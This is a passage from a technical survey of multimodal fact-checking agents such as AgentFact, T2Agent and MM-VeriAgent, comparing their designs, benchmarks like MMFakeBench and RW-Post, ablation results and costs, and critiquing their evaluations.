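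The same example has a flaw that Jung and colleagues don't mention. The text report cites the website World Record Academy for the age of the oldest known mother, but the cross-modal report lists that website among the sources that had repeated the hoax. The three agents don't see each other's reports, and the final justification still included the record age, though the verdict did not depend on it.

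The conflict was also easy to resolve, because the sources included articles by Snopes, Africa Check and other fact-checkers that had already debunked the story. Cao and colleagues say they excluded fact-checking websites from the stored evidence, but some evidently remained. The example is therefore weak evidence of how well VILLAIN handles conflicting sources when no fact-check is available.

Jung and colleagues tested the value of the reports by removing the three agents and giving the retrieved evidence directly to the fourth. On the development set, the share of correct verdicts with good enough evidence fell with every backbone they tried:

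| Backbone | With reports | Without reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.1% | 38.6% |

The pattern is consistent, but each difference is only five to seven claims. Jung and colleagues averaged five evaluations, but these seem to have repeated only the grading, not the checks, because the accuracy they report without the evidence requirement did not vary. They also didn't compare the three agents with one general agent that writes a single report, so the benefit may come from summarising the evidence, whether or not the work is divided between text and images.

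*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) describes a system that splits the work between only two models. An Analyzer assesses the evidence in the images, and a Verifier uses this assessment, the claim and the other evidence to choose a verdict. The split is meant to let the Verifier adjust how much it relies on the images, which are more useful for some claims than others. The best version with open models uses Llama-3.2-V as the Analyzer and Qwen2-VL as the Verifier. Both received extra training on MOCHEG, so the design does not rely on prompting alone.

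### RW-Post and its five agents

RW-Post (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of image-text claims that keeps the original social media posts, which many earlier collections lack. The researchers started with 13,000 Snopes articles from 2017 to 2024 and used GPT-4o to extract the post, its images, the fact-checker's reasoning and the evidence for each point. They then removed claims that did not depend on their image, and images stamped with words such as "fake" that would give away the answer.

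The main set contains 1,520 claims labelled true, false or unproven, of which 1,268 are for testing. Another 218 claims, which are partly true or out of date, form a separate set. In a manual check of 100 articles, GPT-4o had correctly extracted the link to the post in 76.4% of the cases where there was one, and most of its errors were missed links.

Xu and colleagues also built a system called AgentFact, which divides a check into five smaller tasks so that each requires less complex reasoning:

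| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Write a plan, with up to three statements to verify and up to three other things to look up |
| Text evidence | Search the web, keep what is relevant and rate the reliability of each website |
| Image analysis | Run a reverse image search, compare the results with the post and look for signs of forgery or a false caption |
| Reasoning | Restate the claim, follow the plan step by step, and give a verdict with a confidence score from 1 to 5 |
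| Explanation | Give the final label and an explanation that cites numbered pieces of evidence |

The text agent labels websites as reliable, unreliable, satirical or unsure. Its prompt tells it to treat a satirical source as a reason to doubt the story, which would have been useful in the Camfield case. The reasoning agent restates the claim first so that it doesn't answer a different question.

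AgentFact searches again if the claim remains unverified or the confidence score is low, whereas DEFAME stops at any definite verdict. AgentFact's model estimates its own confidence, so an overconfident model would still stop too early. AgentFact's reasoning prompt also lets the model add evidence "based on your own knowledge", with a source and a link. This makes it harder to tell how much of a verdict comes from the search, and a language model can invent a link.

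Xu and colleagues compared AgentFact with DEFAME and with LEMMA, a 2024 system that adds outside knowledge to a multimodal model's judgement. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same search service. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites and any page published on or after the date of the original fact-check. This is looser than DEFAME's usual limit, the date of the claim, because it admits pages that appeared while the claim was spreading. The table gives accuracy, with macro-F1 in brackets:

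| Test | LEMMA | DEFAME | AgentFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-Post | 42.1% (0.40) | 46.5% (0.43) | 57.8% (0.49) |
| ClaimReview2024+ | 14.5% (0.15) | 52.1% (0.30) | 67.0% (0.51) |
| MOCHEG | 37.5% (0.26) | 46.0% (0.44) | 48.2% (0.50) |
| NewsCLIPpings | 58.2% (0.51) | 60.8% (0.60) | 59.7% (0.56) |

AgentFact did best on the first three tests. On NewsCLIPpings, which pairs news photographs with either their own captions or captions from other pictures, DEFAME was slightly ahead. All three systems scored far below the 86.5% reached by Sniffer, a detector trained on that collection.

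AgentFact's accuracy on RW-Post is less impressive than the comparison with DEFAME suggests. Xu and colleagues' recall figures for each label imply that about 64% of the test claims are false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right more often than AgentFact, though the program's macro-F1 would have been only about 0.26. AgentFact may also have had an advantage on RW-Post because its developers used other claims from the same collection to write its prompts. That does not explain its lead on ClaimReview2024+, which Braun and colleagues created to test DEFAME.

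In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the RW-Post claims without any agents or searches, and varied what it could see:

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.6% | 0.26 |
| Text and image | 34.5% | 0.30 |
| Text and the fact-checkers' evidence | 84.5% | 0.68 |
| Text, image and the fact-checkers' evidence | 83.8% | 0.69 |

A small model given the right evidence and a single prompt scored about 26 points higher than five agents that had to find their own evidence. Some of this advantage may be artificial, since GPT-4o extracted the evidence from the Snopes articles and its descriptions could hint at the verdict. Still, the size of the gap suggests that finding evidence is a bigger problem than organising the reasoning. Once the model had the evidence, giving it the image as well made almost no difference.

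The ablation of AgentFact points the same way. Xu and colleagues ran it on an earlier version that did not yet rate websites.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 57.0% | 0.49 |
| Without the interim reasoning that selects useful evidence | 54.1% | 0.47 |
| Without image analysis | 53.4% | 0.47 |
| Without strategy | 52.7% | 0.47 |
| Without text evidence | 37.3% | 0.33 |

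Removing an agent also removes its work, so the drop without text evidence reflects the loss of web search more than the loss of a specialist. Testing whether specialists help would require giving a single agent all the same tasks and tools, which Xu and colleagues did not do.

Three people also rated the explanations for 40 claims, on a scale where 1 is the best score. For sound reasoning, AgentFact scored 0.77 and LEMMA scored 0.45, while reasoning taken from the Snopes articles scored 0.97. The raters did not see explanations from DEFAME.

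Two published cases show how information can go wrong between agents. In one, the claim was that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. AgentFact correctly answered "false", but its evidence was a Getty Images search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos". The image analysis had treated the mismatch between this title and the claim as proof that the caption was false. The fact-checker had found the original caption, which described a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004.

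The other claim was that a photograph showed Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at the Live Aid concert in 1985. This is true, but AgentFact answered "false" because it found only pages saying that each singer had appeared there. Its reasoning prompt includes a warning that a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. The agents did not find the video and archive photographs that the fact-checker had relied on.

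### Several models with the same task

*Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes OR²-MAS, which uses several agents without giving them different roles. The paper focuses mainly on failures, such as a search that returns irrelevant pages or a model that doesn't respond. OR²-MAS gives the same claim and evidence to Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, three models of about 70 billion parameters each. Each model returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason, without seeing the others' reasoning. Three smaller models are available as replacements.

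The program then calculates two numbers:

C = number of models that chose the most common verdict / number of models

U = 1 − (sum of those models' confidence scores / number of models)

C measures agreement and U measures uncertainty. The program stops if C is at least 0.6 and U is at most 0.2, and otherwise searches for more evidence.

With three models, these thresholds let the program stop early only if all three agree, with an average confidence of at least 0.8. If only two agree, C is 0.67, which is high enough, but U is at least 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, which is too high, even if both are completely confident.

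OR²-MAS reached 92.0% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 67.4% without retrieval and 89.8% with one round of retrieval and a simple majority vote. Retrieval accounts for most of the gain, and the rules for searching again add about two points. Yang and colleagues do not compare the three models' combined accuracy with that of the best model alone, so the effect of voting is unknown. The false examples in this test are swapped captions rather than real misinformation.

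### One prompt for the whole check

The AIC CTU system, which came third in the AVerImaTeC competition, calls its model only once per claim. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, wanted a system that would be cheap and easy for others to reproduce. Ordinary program code does all the searching before the model, GPT-5.1, is involved:

1. The program selects seven passages from the stored web pages, balancing their similarity to the claim against their variety.
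2. It runs a reverse image search on each claim image with Google Lens, discards pages published after the claim and keeps the text of up to nine others.
3. It numbers the sources and puts them into one prompt, with example questions from similar claims in the training set.
4. GPT-5.1 reads the prompt together with the claim and its images, and writes the complete fact-check.

The prompt requires up to ten questions that cover "all the facts needed" to check the claim, each with an answer and the number of a source. The model must then rate its agreement with each of the four verdicts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before naming the most likely one and justifying it. The ratings make the model consider the rarer verdicts, and could show a reader when the decision was close. Ullrich and Drchal don't test whether the ratings improve the verdict.

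The answers come before the verdict, as the reasons do in DEFAME, but the justification comes after it and so can't influence it. Using a single call also avoids losing detail when one agent summarises evidence for another, because GPT-5.1 has all the selected passages in its input when it decides.

However, Ullrich and Drchal left out the images from those pages because the model might confuse them with the images in the claim. They tell the model only that each page appeared alongside a similar picture. GPT-5.1 therefore could not have compared the edited photograph of Alice Weidel with the 2016 original, and would have needed a page that described the difference in words. A similar picture may also show a different event.

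The model costs an average of $0.013 per claim, and the reverse image search adds $0.003 per image. Downloading the pages through a paid service can cost up to $0.05 per image, but Ullrich and Drchal recommend a free program instead.

AIC CTU scored well above the competition's baseline, which needs several calls, but this doesn't prove that one call is better. AIC CTU uses GPT-5.1, a much newer model than the baseline's Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the two systems also search differently. Ullrich and Drchal also did not test their system without reverse image search.

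The paper's only ablation tested the format of the evidence. With only the answers submitted as evidence, 31% of the verdicts on the development set counted as correct with good enough evidence. Putting each question before its answer raised this to 39%. Much of this gain probably comes from how the automatic grader scores the evidence, because an answer such as "No, in 2015" means little without its question.

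Cao and colleagues also warn that a model that writes a question and its answer in the same step may take the answer from memory instead of the sources. This concern applies to both AIC CTU and VILLAIN. AIC CTU's prompt includes instructions to take facts from the numbered sources, but also to give the most likely verdict according to the model's "best knowledge". A person can use the source number beside an answer to check it, but the program does not do this check.

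The fixed searches are another weakness. Google Lens often found nothing for older claims or for images with explicit content, and the system could not try a different search when this happened. Ullrich and Drchal suggest adding a model that decides for each claim whether to search by text, by image or both.

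## How does the agent choose its next step?

DEFAME's backbone model chooses the tools and writes a new plan in every round. MMD-Agent runs the same checks in the same order on every item. T2Agent starts several lines of inquiry, scores them and continues with the most promising one. MM-VeriAgent uses a small model trained to pick tools. Three of these systems have published results on MMFakeBench, so they can be roughly compared, although their backbones differ.

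### What MMFakeBench contains

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled the 11,000 image-text pairs in *MMFakeBench* from older collections and from text and pictures they generated with AI. A system has to decide whether each pair is real and, if it isn't, whether the fault lies in the text, the image or the match between the two.

| Label | Share | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 30% | Captioned pictures from four news outlets, Reddit and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs |
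| False text | 30% | Rumours from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and inventions by ChatGPT, each with a picture that fits |
| False image | 10% | True captions with Photoshopped or AI-generated pictures that conflict with the facts |
| Mismatch | 30% | Captions and pictures that don't belong together, or pairs with a small edit to one side |

For half of the false images, Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT to imagine being a science fiction writer and add something impossible to a true caption. A caption about boats on the Thames led to a picture with the Queen's face in the river. Someone trying to deceive the public would more likely choose a believable scene, such as the robbed couple in Paris, which a check for impossible content could easily miss.

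Each item has only one label, even if more than one thing is wrong with it. Many of the false texts come with an AI-generated picture but are still labeled "false text". The boundary between "false text" and "mismatch" can also be unclear. In one mismatch item, the caption states that the footballer Alberto Moreno "cries after scoring" a goal. The word "cries" is an edit, so the text could just as well be called false. Liu and colleagues tried to filter out edits that made a caption factually wrong, but this one remained.

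Liu and colleagues also gave 80 people 50 items each. The participants chose the right label for 37.9% of the items and correctly judged whether an item was real or fake 56.8% of the time. Always answering "fake" would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the test is difficult and realistic, but ambiguous labels may partly explain them.

### One order for every item

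MMD-Agent, which Liu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, splits the task into three checks:

1. **Text.** The model picks out the main people and things in the text, looks them up on Wikipedia and decides whether anything contradicts the text.
2. **Image.** The model describes the picture and decides whether it shows something that conflicts with facts or common sense.
3. **Match.** The model decides whether the picture and the text belong together.

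The first check that fails determines the label, and an item that passes all three counts as real. The model can choose what to look up, but it can't change the order or return to an earlier check.

On the 10,000 items of the test set, with GPT-4V as the backbone, the three checks helped with one task and not the other:

| Accuracy of GPT-4V | Single prompt | MMD-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among the four labels | 54.2% | 61.0% |
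| Telling real from fake | 76.4% | 75.0% |

MMD-Agent was therefore better at naming the source of a falsehood, but no better at noticing that there was one.

Much of the improvement came from asking separate questions. With the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B, splitting the task this way raised macro-F1 from 0.26 to 0.36. Having the model reason about each question, with help from Wikipedia, raised it to 0.50. Without Wikipedia the score was 0.44, and most of the loss was on false texts. The full procedure took 49 seconds per item, versus 6 for a single prompt.

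The order of the checks matters a great deal. Cui, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *T2Agent*, ran MMD-Agent with GPT-4o in three different orders:

| Order | Accuracy on the four labels |
|---|---|
| Text, image, match | 61.6% |
| Image, match, text | 50.3% |
| Match, text, image | 49.7% |

They attribute this to early mistakes, which later checks cannot correct. The labelling rules probably contribute too. If a false text comes with an AI-generated picture, a system that starts with the image may output "false image", which is reasonable but the wrong label. Starting with the text happens to match how Liu and colleagues labelled such items.

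An agent with a fixed sequence of steps also continues when one of them fails. *MERIT* reports a new test of MMD-Agent with GPT-4o-mini. The model refused to analyse the image for 93.1% of items, and Wikipedia had too little information for 54.6% of queries. MMD-Agent has no other tool for either case. It still distinguished real from fake items with 72.5% accuracy.

### Searching a tree of checks

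Cui and colleagues designed T2Agent to avoid committing to one order of tool calls. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The search builds a tree of possible moves, follows some of them to see where they lead, and uses the results to decide which part of the tree to explore next. In T2Agent, each move is a tool call.

The tree has one main branch for each possible source of falsehood, which again are text, image and match. Before the search begins, the model estimates how likely each of them is, so that it can start with the most likely one. Each round then works as follows:

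1. The program selects a branch.
2. The model writes down what it needs to find out, calls a tool and reads the result. It repeats this until it has an answer for that branch or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
3. The model gives the attempt two scores.
4. The program uses the scores to update the value of the branch.

Cui and colleagues chose the agent's tools in advance. Their full toolkit covers web search, forgery detection, checking for impossible scenes, answering questions about the image, recognizing people and objects, and TinEye, a reverse image search engine that can show when a picture first appeared online. Because too many tools might overwhelm the model, they looked for the best subset for each benchmark, testing each candidate on 100 items.

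Testing every subset would be slow, so they used Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts how well untested subsets would do, based on the results so far. The program then tests the subset with the highest expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f(x⁺), 0)]

Here f(x) is the performance of subset x, and x⁺ is the best subset so far. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would reward worse subsets. For MMFakeBench, this procedure started with two basic tools, Wikipedia and questions about the image, and added Google search and a Baidu program that recognises objects and public figures. The published prompts for the benchmark don't include TinEye, so the agent couldn't trace a picture's history.

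Choosing the tools this way requires 100 items with known answers, even though T2Agent's backbone needs no training and Cui and colleagues describe the agent as training-free. Someone setting up the agent for a new kind of claim would first need to collect and label such items.

#### How the agent picks a branch

The first of the two scores rates the reasoning so far, including whether the actions made sense. The second, a confidence score, rates how well the evidence supports the answer. The backbone assigns both on a scale from 1 to 10, so the agent is evaluating its own work. The program converts both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them to get the value V.

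To select a branch, the program calculates

V / (N + 1) + C × √(ln(Nparent + 1) / (N + 1))

and takes the branch with the highest result. N is the number of times it has visited this branch, and Nparent is the number of visits to the point above it in the tree. The first term favours branches with good results. The second favours branches that the program has neglected, and the constant C sets how much this counts.

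Suppose there have been three visits in total. One branch has had a single visit and has a value of 0.8, while another has had none and has a value of 0. With C = 1, the results are:

- visited branch: 0.8/2 + √(ln 4 / 2) = 0.40 + 0.83 = 1.23
- unvisited branch: 0 + √(ln 4 / 1) = 1.18

The program therefore returns to the branch it has already visited. If the value is still 0.8 after that visit, the formula's result drops to 1.00 for that branch and rises to 1.27 for the unvisited one, so the program switches. Standard versions of the method give every unvisited branch a very large bonus, which forces the program to try each of them once. T2Agent's formula lets the program follow up a promising branch before it has tried all the others.

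The paper leaves some doubt about how the agent really behaves, however. Cui and colleagues set C to 2 in their experiments, and the step-by-step listing of the algorithm in their appendix doesn't divide V by N + 1. In the example above, these differences change the choice:

| Version | Visited branch | Unvisited branch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, C = 1 | 1.23 | 1.18 | Visited |
| Formula, C = 2 | 2.07 | 2.35 | Unvisited |
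| Appendix listing, C = 2 | 2.47 | 2.35 | Visited |

Anyone trying to reproduce the agent from the paper would have to guess which version produced the published results.

In one published example, the search worked as intended. The caption states that Mitt Romney announced Paul Ryan as his running mate in front of the battleship USS Wisconsin in August 2012. The agent first examined the picture, detected a man on a stage in front of a crowd, and answered "mismatch", but this attempt scored only 0.2. It then searched Google and confirmed that the event had taken place, with a score of 0.8. In the third round it checked the picture again, specifically for a naval ship, and found none. This time "mismatch" scored 0.8.

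The label was right, and MMD-Agent could not have gone back to the picture in this way. But the evidence is weak, because a photographer at the same event could have taken the picture with the ship out of frame. Tracing the photograph to its original caption would have settled the question.

#### How the branches become a verdict

An item is real only if nothing is wrong with the text, the image or the match between them. If the program finds with high confidence that the part checked in one branch is fine, it stops exploring that branch and spends its remaining effort on the others. If it finds a falsehood with high confidence, it ends the search and labels the item accordingly.

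When the search ends without such a clear result, the program combines the branches. It first turns each answer into a probability p that this part is false. A branch that answered "fake" with a confidence of 0.6 has p = 0.6, and one that answered "real" with a confidence of 0.8 has p = 0.2. With three branches, the probability that the item is real is then

p(real) = [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]^(1/3)

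The program compares p(real) with each of the three fake-probabilities and chooses the label with the highest value. If the fake-probabilities are 0.2 for text, 0.3 for image and 0.6 for match, p(real) is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.607. Because this is slightly more than 0.6, the program labels the item real, even though one of the three checks found a falsehood.

Cui and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the branches provide independent evidence. But if the three faults were independent, the probability that none was present would be 0.224, the value before the cube root is taken. The root turns this into an average per branch, which prevents "real" from losing merely because it needs three checks to succeed, but the result is no longer the probability that the item is real.

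The faults are not independent in this benchmark anyway. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, define the four labels as mutually exclusive, which means that an item has at most one labelled fault. One can build this into the calculation by considering only the four permitted outcomes. For "mismatch", the text and image must be fine and the match must be wrong, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. Doing the same for the other labels and scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives a different verdict:

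| Label | T2Agent's rule | At most one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real | **0.607** | 0.315 |
| False text | 0.200 | 0.079 |
| False image | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| Mismatch | 0.600 | **0.472** |

This correction still treats the errors of the three checks as unrelated, which is doubtful because the same model runs and then grades all three. If the model misunderstands the caption, the mistake can affect both the text check and the match check.

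The model can also be confident in a wrong answer. In one published failure, the caption describes the tennis player Andy Murray returning a ball to Yen-Hsun Lu, but the picture shows a man holding a trophy. The agent asked whether the man was "a tennis player celebrating a victory", was told that he probably was, and concluded that the picture matched the caption. The three branches scored 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 for "nothing wrong", so no method of combining them would have produced the right label. Cui and colleagues don't report how many items reached the vote, so it is unclear how much the voting rule matters overall.

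### Whether the tree search helps

Cui and colleagues found that T2Agent was much more accurate than MMD-Agent with all three OpenAI models they tried. Jiang and colleagues, who were testing a competing system, found the opposite with two open models from Alibaba. Both teams used 1,000 items with the same mix of labels.

| Backbone | Tested by | MMD-Agent | T2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Cui and colleagues | 42.4% | 56.9% |
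| GPT-4o-mini | Cui and colleagues | 48.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | Cui and colleagues | 61.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Jiang and colleagues | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Jiang and colleagues | 59.4% | 54.3% |

The size of the backbone probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because T2Agent did well with GPT-4.1-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series. The Qwen models may have been worse at scoring their own attempts, or the second team's version of T2Agent may have had different tools. Jiang and colleagues do complain that T2Agent relies on outside services that may not be available. Each team also had a reason to prefer its own result, so tree search's advantage remains unproven.

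T2Agent also seems to search less than its design suggests. With GPT-4.1-nano it took an average of 2.28 rounds, so for many items it stopped before visiting all three branches. Choosing the first branch at random lowered accuracy only slightly, from 56.9% to 56.0%, and raised the average to 2.40 rounds. For most items, the search could have done little more than determine which check came first and whether one was repeated.

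In the same setting, T2Agent reached 53.4% with only the basic tools, so the additional tools accounted for 3.5 points of its 14.5-point lead over MMD-Agent. The other 11 points came from the tree search, the scores, the new prompts and the vote combined, which Cui and colleagues did not test separately. LRQ-FACT, a fixed procedure that writes all its questions in advance, came quite close to T2Agent. It had a macro-F1 of 0.72 with GPT-4o in 2024, compared with 0.76 for T2Agent, though the two may have been tested on different items.

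The search is expensive. Running the benchmark with GPT-4o cost $1,637 for T2Agent and $344 for MMD-Agent, and with GPT-4.1-nano the difference was eightfold.

Jiang and colleagues tried another way of using more computation, in which the model answers five times and a second model picks the best answer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised MMD-Agent's accuracy from 59.4% to 60.1% but lowered that of a single prompt from 46.9% to 45.7%. Their own system, AgentM3D, reached 62.0% by adding critics that check the reasoning about text and images against the output of other tools. Adding another critic to check whether the text and image match made the results slightly worse.

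### Learning which tool to use

*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) moves most of the computation from checking claims to training the agent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a program adjusts it to make the better attempts more likely. The agent is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

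They began by testing 13 candidate tools on balanced sets of 300 real and 300 false items. They kept a tool only if it did better than GPT-5-mini working alone, or improved GPT-5-mini's results when the model could use it. Nine tools passed:

- for text, Wikipedia, Google, a program that picks out names, and a language model that checks facts;
- for images, three specialised detectors of forged or AI-generated pictures, and a model that describes signs of manipulation;
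- for the match, a program that writes captions.

The captioning program raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on mismatches from 53% to 92%. A gain this large is surprising because GPT-5-mini can process images directly.

The agent may use tools in up to three turns before it answers. It names a tool but does not write a search query, because each tool always receives the same input for a given item. It therefore learns a narrower task than the one DEFAME's planner performs. It can decide to search Google, but it can't reword a failed search or look up a name it found in the results.

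The training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate 8,000 checks by GPT-5-mini. Then it practised on 2,000 other items, making four attempts at each. A program gave every attempt a reward:

R = 0.3 × verdict + 2 × source + 2 × source × evidence + 0.3 × format

"Verdict" is 1 if the model correctly answered real or fake, and 0 otherwise. "Source" is 1 if it chose the right one of the four labels, and "format" is 1 if the program could read the answer. "Evidence" measures the overlap between the evidence the model cited and a reference set, calculated as the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Because the formula multiplies evidence by source, the model gets no reward for good evidence if its label is wrong.

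The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other three at the same item. The program subtracts the average reward of the four attempts and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the attempt's advantage. Here is an invented example for a fake item:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, all the reference evidence | 4.6 | +1.25 |
| Right label, half the evidence | 3.6 | +0.71 |
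| "Fake", but with the wrong source | 0.6 | −0.90 |
| "Real" | 0.3 | −1.06 |

Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The evidence term seems useful, because without it the finished agent's accuracy on the four labels was 66.1% instead of 70.4%. The formula doesn't penalize tool use, so the agent has a reason to stop early only if further results would confuse it.

Running the tools during training would have been slow, since the model makes thousands of attempts and several of the tools are large programs. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check every training item five times beforehand and stored all the tool results. When the model called a tool during training, it received the stored result. The stored results covered every call and cut the time per item from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. This method works only because the tool inputs are fixed. If the agent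 could write its own search queries, most would have no stored result.

The training raised the backbone's accuracy on the four labels from 34.3%, when it answered directly without tools, to 70.4%, and its macro-F1 from 0.25 to 0.72. Li and colleagues measured both on 1,000 items they had kept out of the training.

### When more tools make the agent worse

Before the training, the nine tools did more harm than good. Li and colleagues gave them to two models with only a prompt to explain their use, and compared the results with MMD-Agent's smaller set and with no tools at all:

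| Backbone and task | No tools | MMD-Agent | Nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four labels | 34.3% | 41.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, real or fake | 72.8% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, four labels | 53.4% | 65.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, real or fake | 78.6% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

With the larger toolkit, the small model's accuracy on the four labels fell to 26.0%, about the same as random guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had too many actions to choose from.

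With the nine tools, GPT-5-mini was better than MMD-Agent at telling real from fake but worse at naming the source of the falsehood. This may also be because it had no rule for which finding takes priority. Four of the tools look for forged or AI-generated pictures, and many of the false texts in MMFakeBench come with such a picture, so the model could easily answer "false image" for these items. MMD-Agent's fixed order gives priority to the text, so the two systems differ in procedure as well as in number of tools.

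Tools can also hurt performance by giving the model misleading evidence. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) built an agent modelled on T2Agent that reached an F1 of about 0.81 on MMFakeBench. Adding the output of forgery detectors lowered the agent's F1 by 0.04 to 0.08 across MMFakeBench and DGM4.

Even ordinary web search can make an agent wrongly reject more real items. With GPT-4o-mini, *MERIT* detected 84.3% of the false texts with web search and 68.7% without it, but the share of real items that it correctly accepted fell from 76.3% to 65.7% when it could search. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fake and real items, was slightly higher without search (73.9% against 72.4%).

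Training largely solved the problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are its results with the nine tools on the four labels:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Imitation of 8,000 checks | 59.6% |
| Imitation of 10,000 checks | 59.8% |
| Imitation of 8,000 checks, then practice on 2,000 items | 70.4% |

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 items added nearly 11 points, while imitating another 2,000 checks made almost no difference. The trained model also did better than GPT-5-mini, the model it had imitated, which scored 57.1% with the same tools. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something the examples had not.

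### What a high score on MMFakeBench means

The trained model may have learned to use tools well, to recognise how Liu and colleagues made their items, or both. Li and colleagues did not train the same model without any tools, so it is difficult to tell which. When they removed groups of tools from the agent, its accuracy fell to 67.2% without the image tools, 63.1% without the text tools and 58.3% without the captioning program. The agent clearly relied on these tools, but a model trained without them might have learned other ways to reach the right label.

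GPT-5.5, OpenAI's 2026 model, scored 71.8% on the four labels from a single prompt with no tools. MM-VeriAgent scored 70.4%, a difference within the margin of error, which is almost three points either way for 1,000 items. On the simpler question of real or fake, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored higher without tools (86.7%) than MM-VeriAgent did with them (83.2%).

Li and colleagues emphasise that a small model has caught up with much larger ones, which is an achievement if the aim is to check many posts cheaply. But the result also means that a model can reach this level on MMFakeBench without looking anything up. Some items, such as the face in the Thames, need only a careful look at the picture. The model may have seen others in training, because the benchmark draws on collections that had been public for years. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 with tools, so tools might still improve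 its score, as MMD-Agent improved GPT-5-mini's by almost 12 points on the four labels.

Much simpler programs also do well on the benchmark after training on it. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained basic classifiers like those that came before the agents. These classifiers don't look anything up and cannot reason about a claim, but the two better types told real from fake with about 78% accuracy. GPT-4V with MMD-Agent had scored 76.8% on a smaller set of items.

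The classifiers must have found patterns that separate the real items from the fake ones, and the way the benchmark was built created some. Liu and colleagues took real items from several of the same collections as the fake ones to make such shortcuts harder. But none of the real texts came from the fact-checking sites or the set of altered Wikipedia sentences that supplied many of the false ones. A classifier can therefore label texts from those sources "fake" by their style, without any knowledge of the subject.

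Such patterns help little on other datasets. When Sharma and Patil applied classifiers trained on MMFakeBench to MiRAGeNews and VLDBench, the average accuracy was 57.8% and 57.4%, compared with about 88% and 64% for classifiers trained on those datasets. Liu and colleagues had earlier trained two existing detectors on 1,000 MMFakeBench items. The detectors' scores on MMFakeBench rose from about 44 to 72 and from 45 to 76, but their scores on DGM4, the dataset they were built for, fell by 20 and 14 points.

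MM-VeriAgent trained on ten times as many items, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on any other benchmark. Agents that prompt an untrained model can't pick up these patterns in the same way, but they also do worse on other material. Jiang and colleagues combined 900 items from MOCHEG, VERITE and a collection of Reddit posts, and ran the agents on them with Qwen3-VL-8B:

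| System | MMFakeBench | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| T2Agent | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| AgentM3D | 62.0% | 48.1% |

T2Agent's developers also tested it on AMG, a collection of news posts with five types of falsehood. With GPT-4o, its accuracy was 57.9%, while a program that always answered "real" would have scored 59.1%. Its macro-F1 of 0.51 shows that it recognised some of the rarer types, but a system trained on AMG reached 0.57.

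## How do agents examine the image itself?

Most of an agent's image tools search elsewhere for information about a picture, such as an older copy or another photograph of the same event. The others analyze only the picture itself, to estimate where it was taken or assess whether it is computer-generated.

| Tool | Input | Output | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | The image or part of it | Web pages with the same or similar images | Where the picture appeared earlier and how others described it |
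| Image search by text | Words | Pictures and the pages they come from | What a person, place or event looked like |
| Comparison | The image and a reference image | Similarities and differences | Whether both are the same photograph, and whether they differ in content |
| Geolocation | The image | Likely countries, with probabilities | Roughly where someone took the picture |
| Detector | The image | "Real" or "fake", with a confidence score | Whether the pixels show traces of editing or AI generation |

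### Why one reverse image search is often not enough

Removing reverse image search lowered DEFAME's accuracy on VERITE more than removing any other tool. The search is most useful when it finds a copy of the image that is older than the event in the claim. A copy from 2010 proves that the Toronto police photograph does not show a protest in 2022, whatever the page says about it. A copy newer than the event is useful only if it has a trustworthy caption. For example, Fox News published the Lahore photograph in 2013, but that date alone would not rule out that someone took it in 2001.

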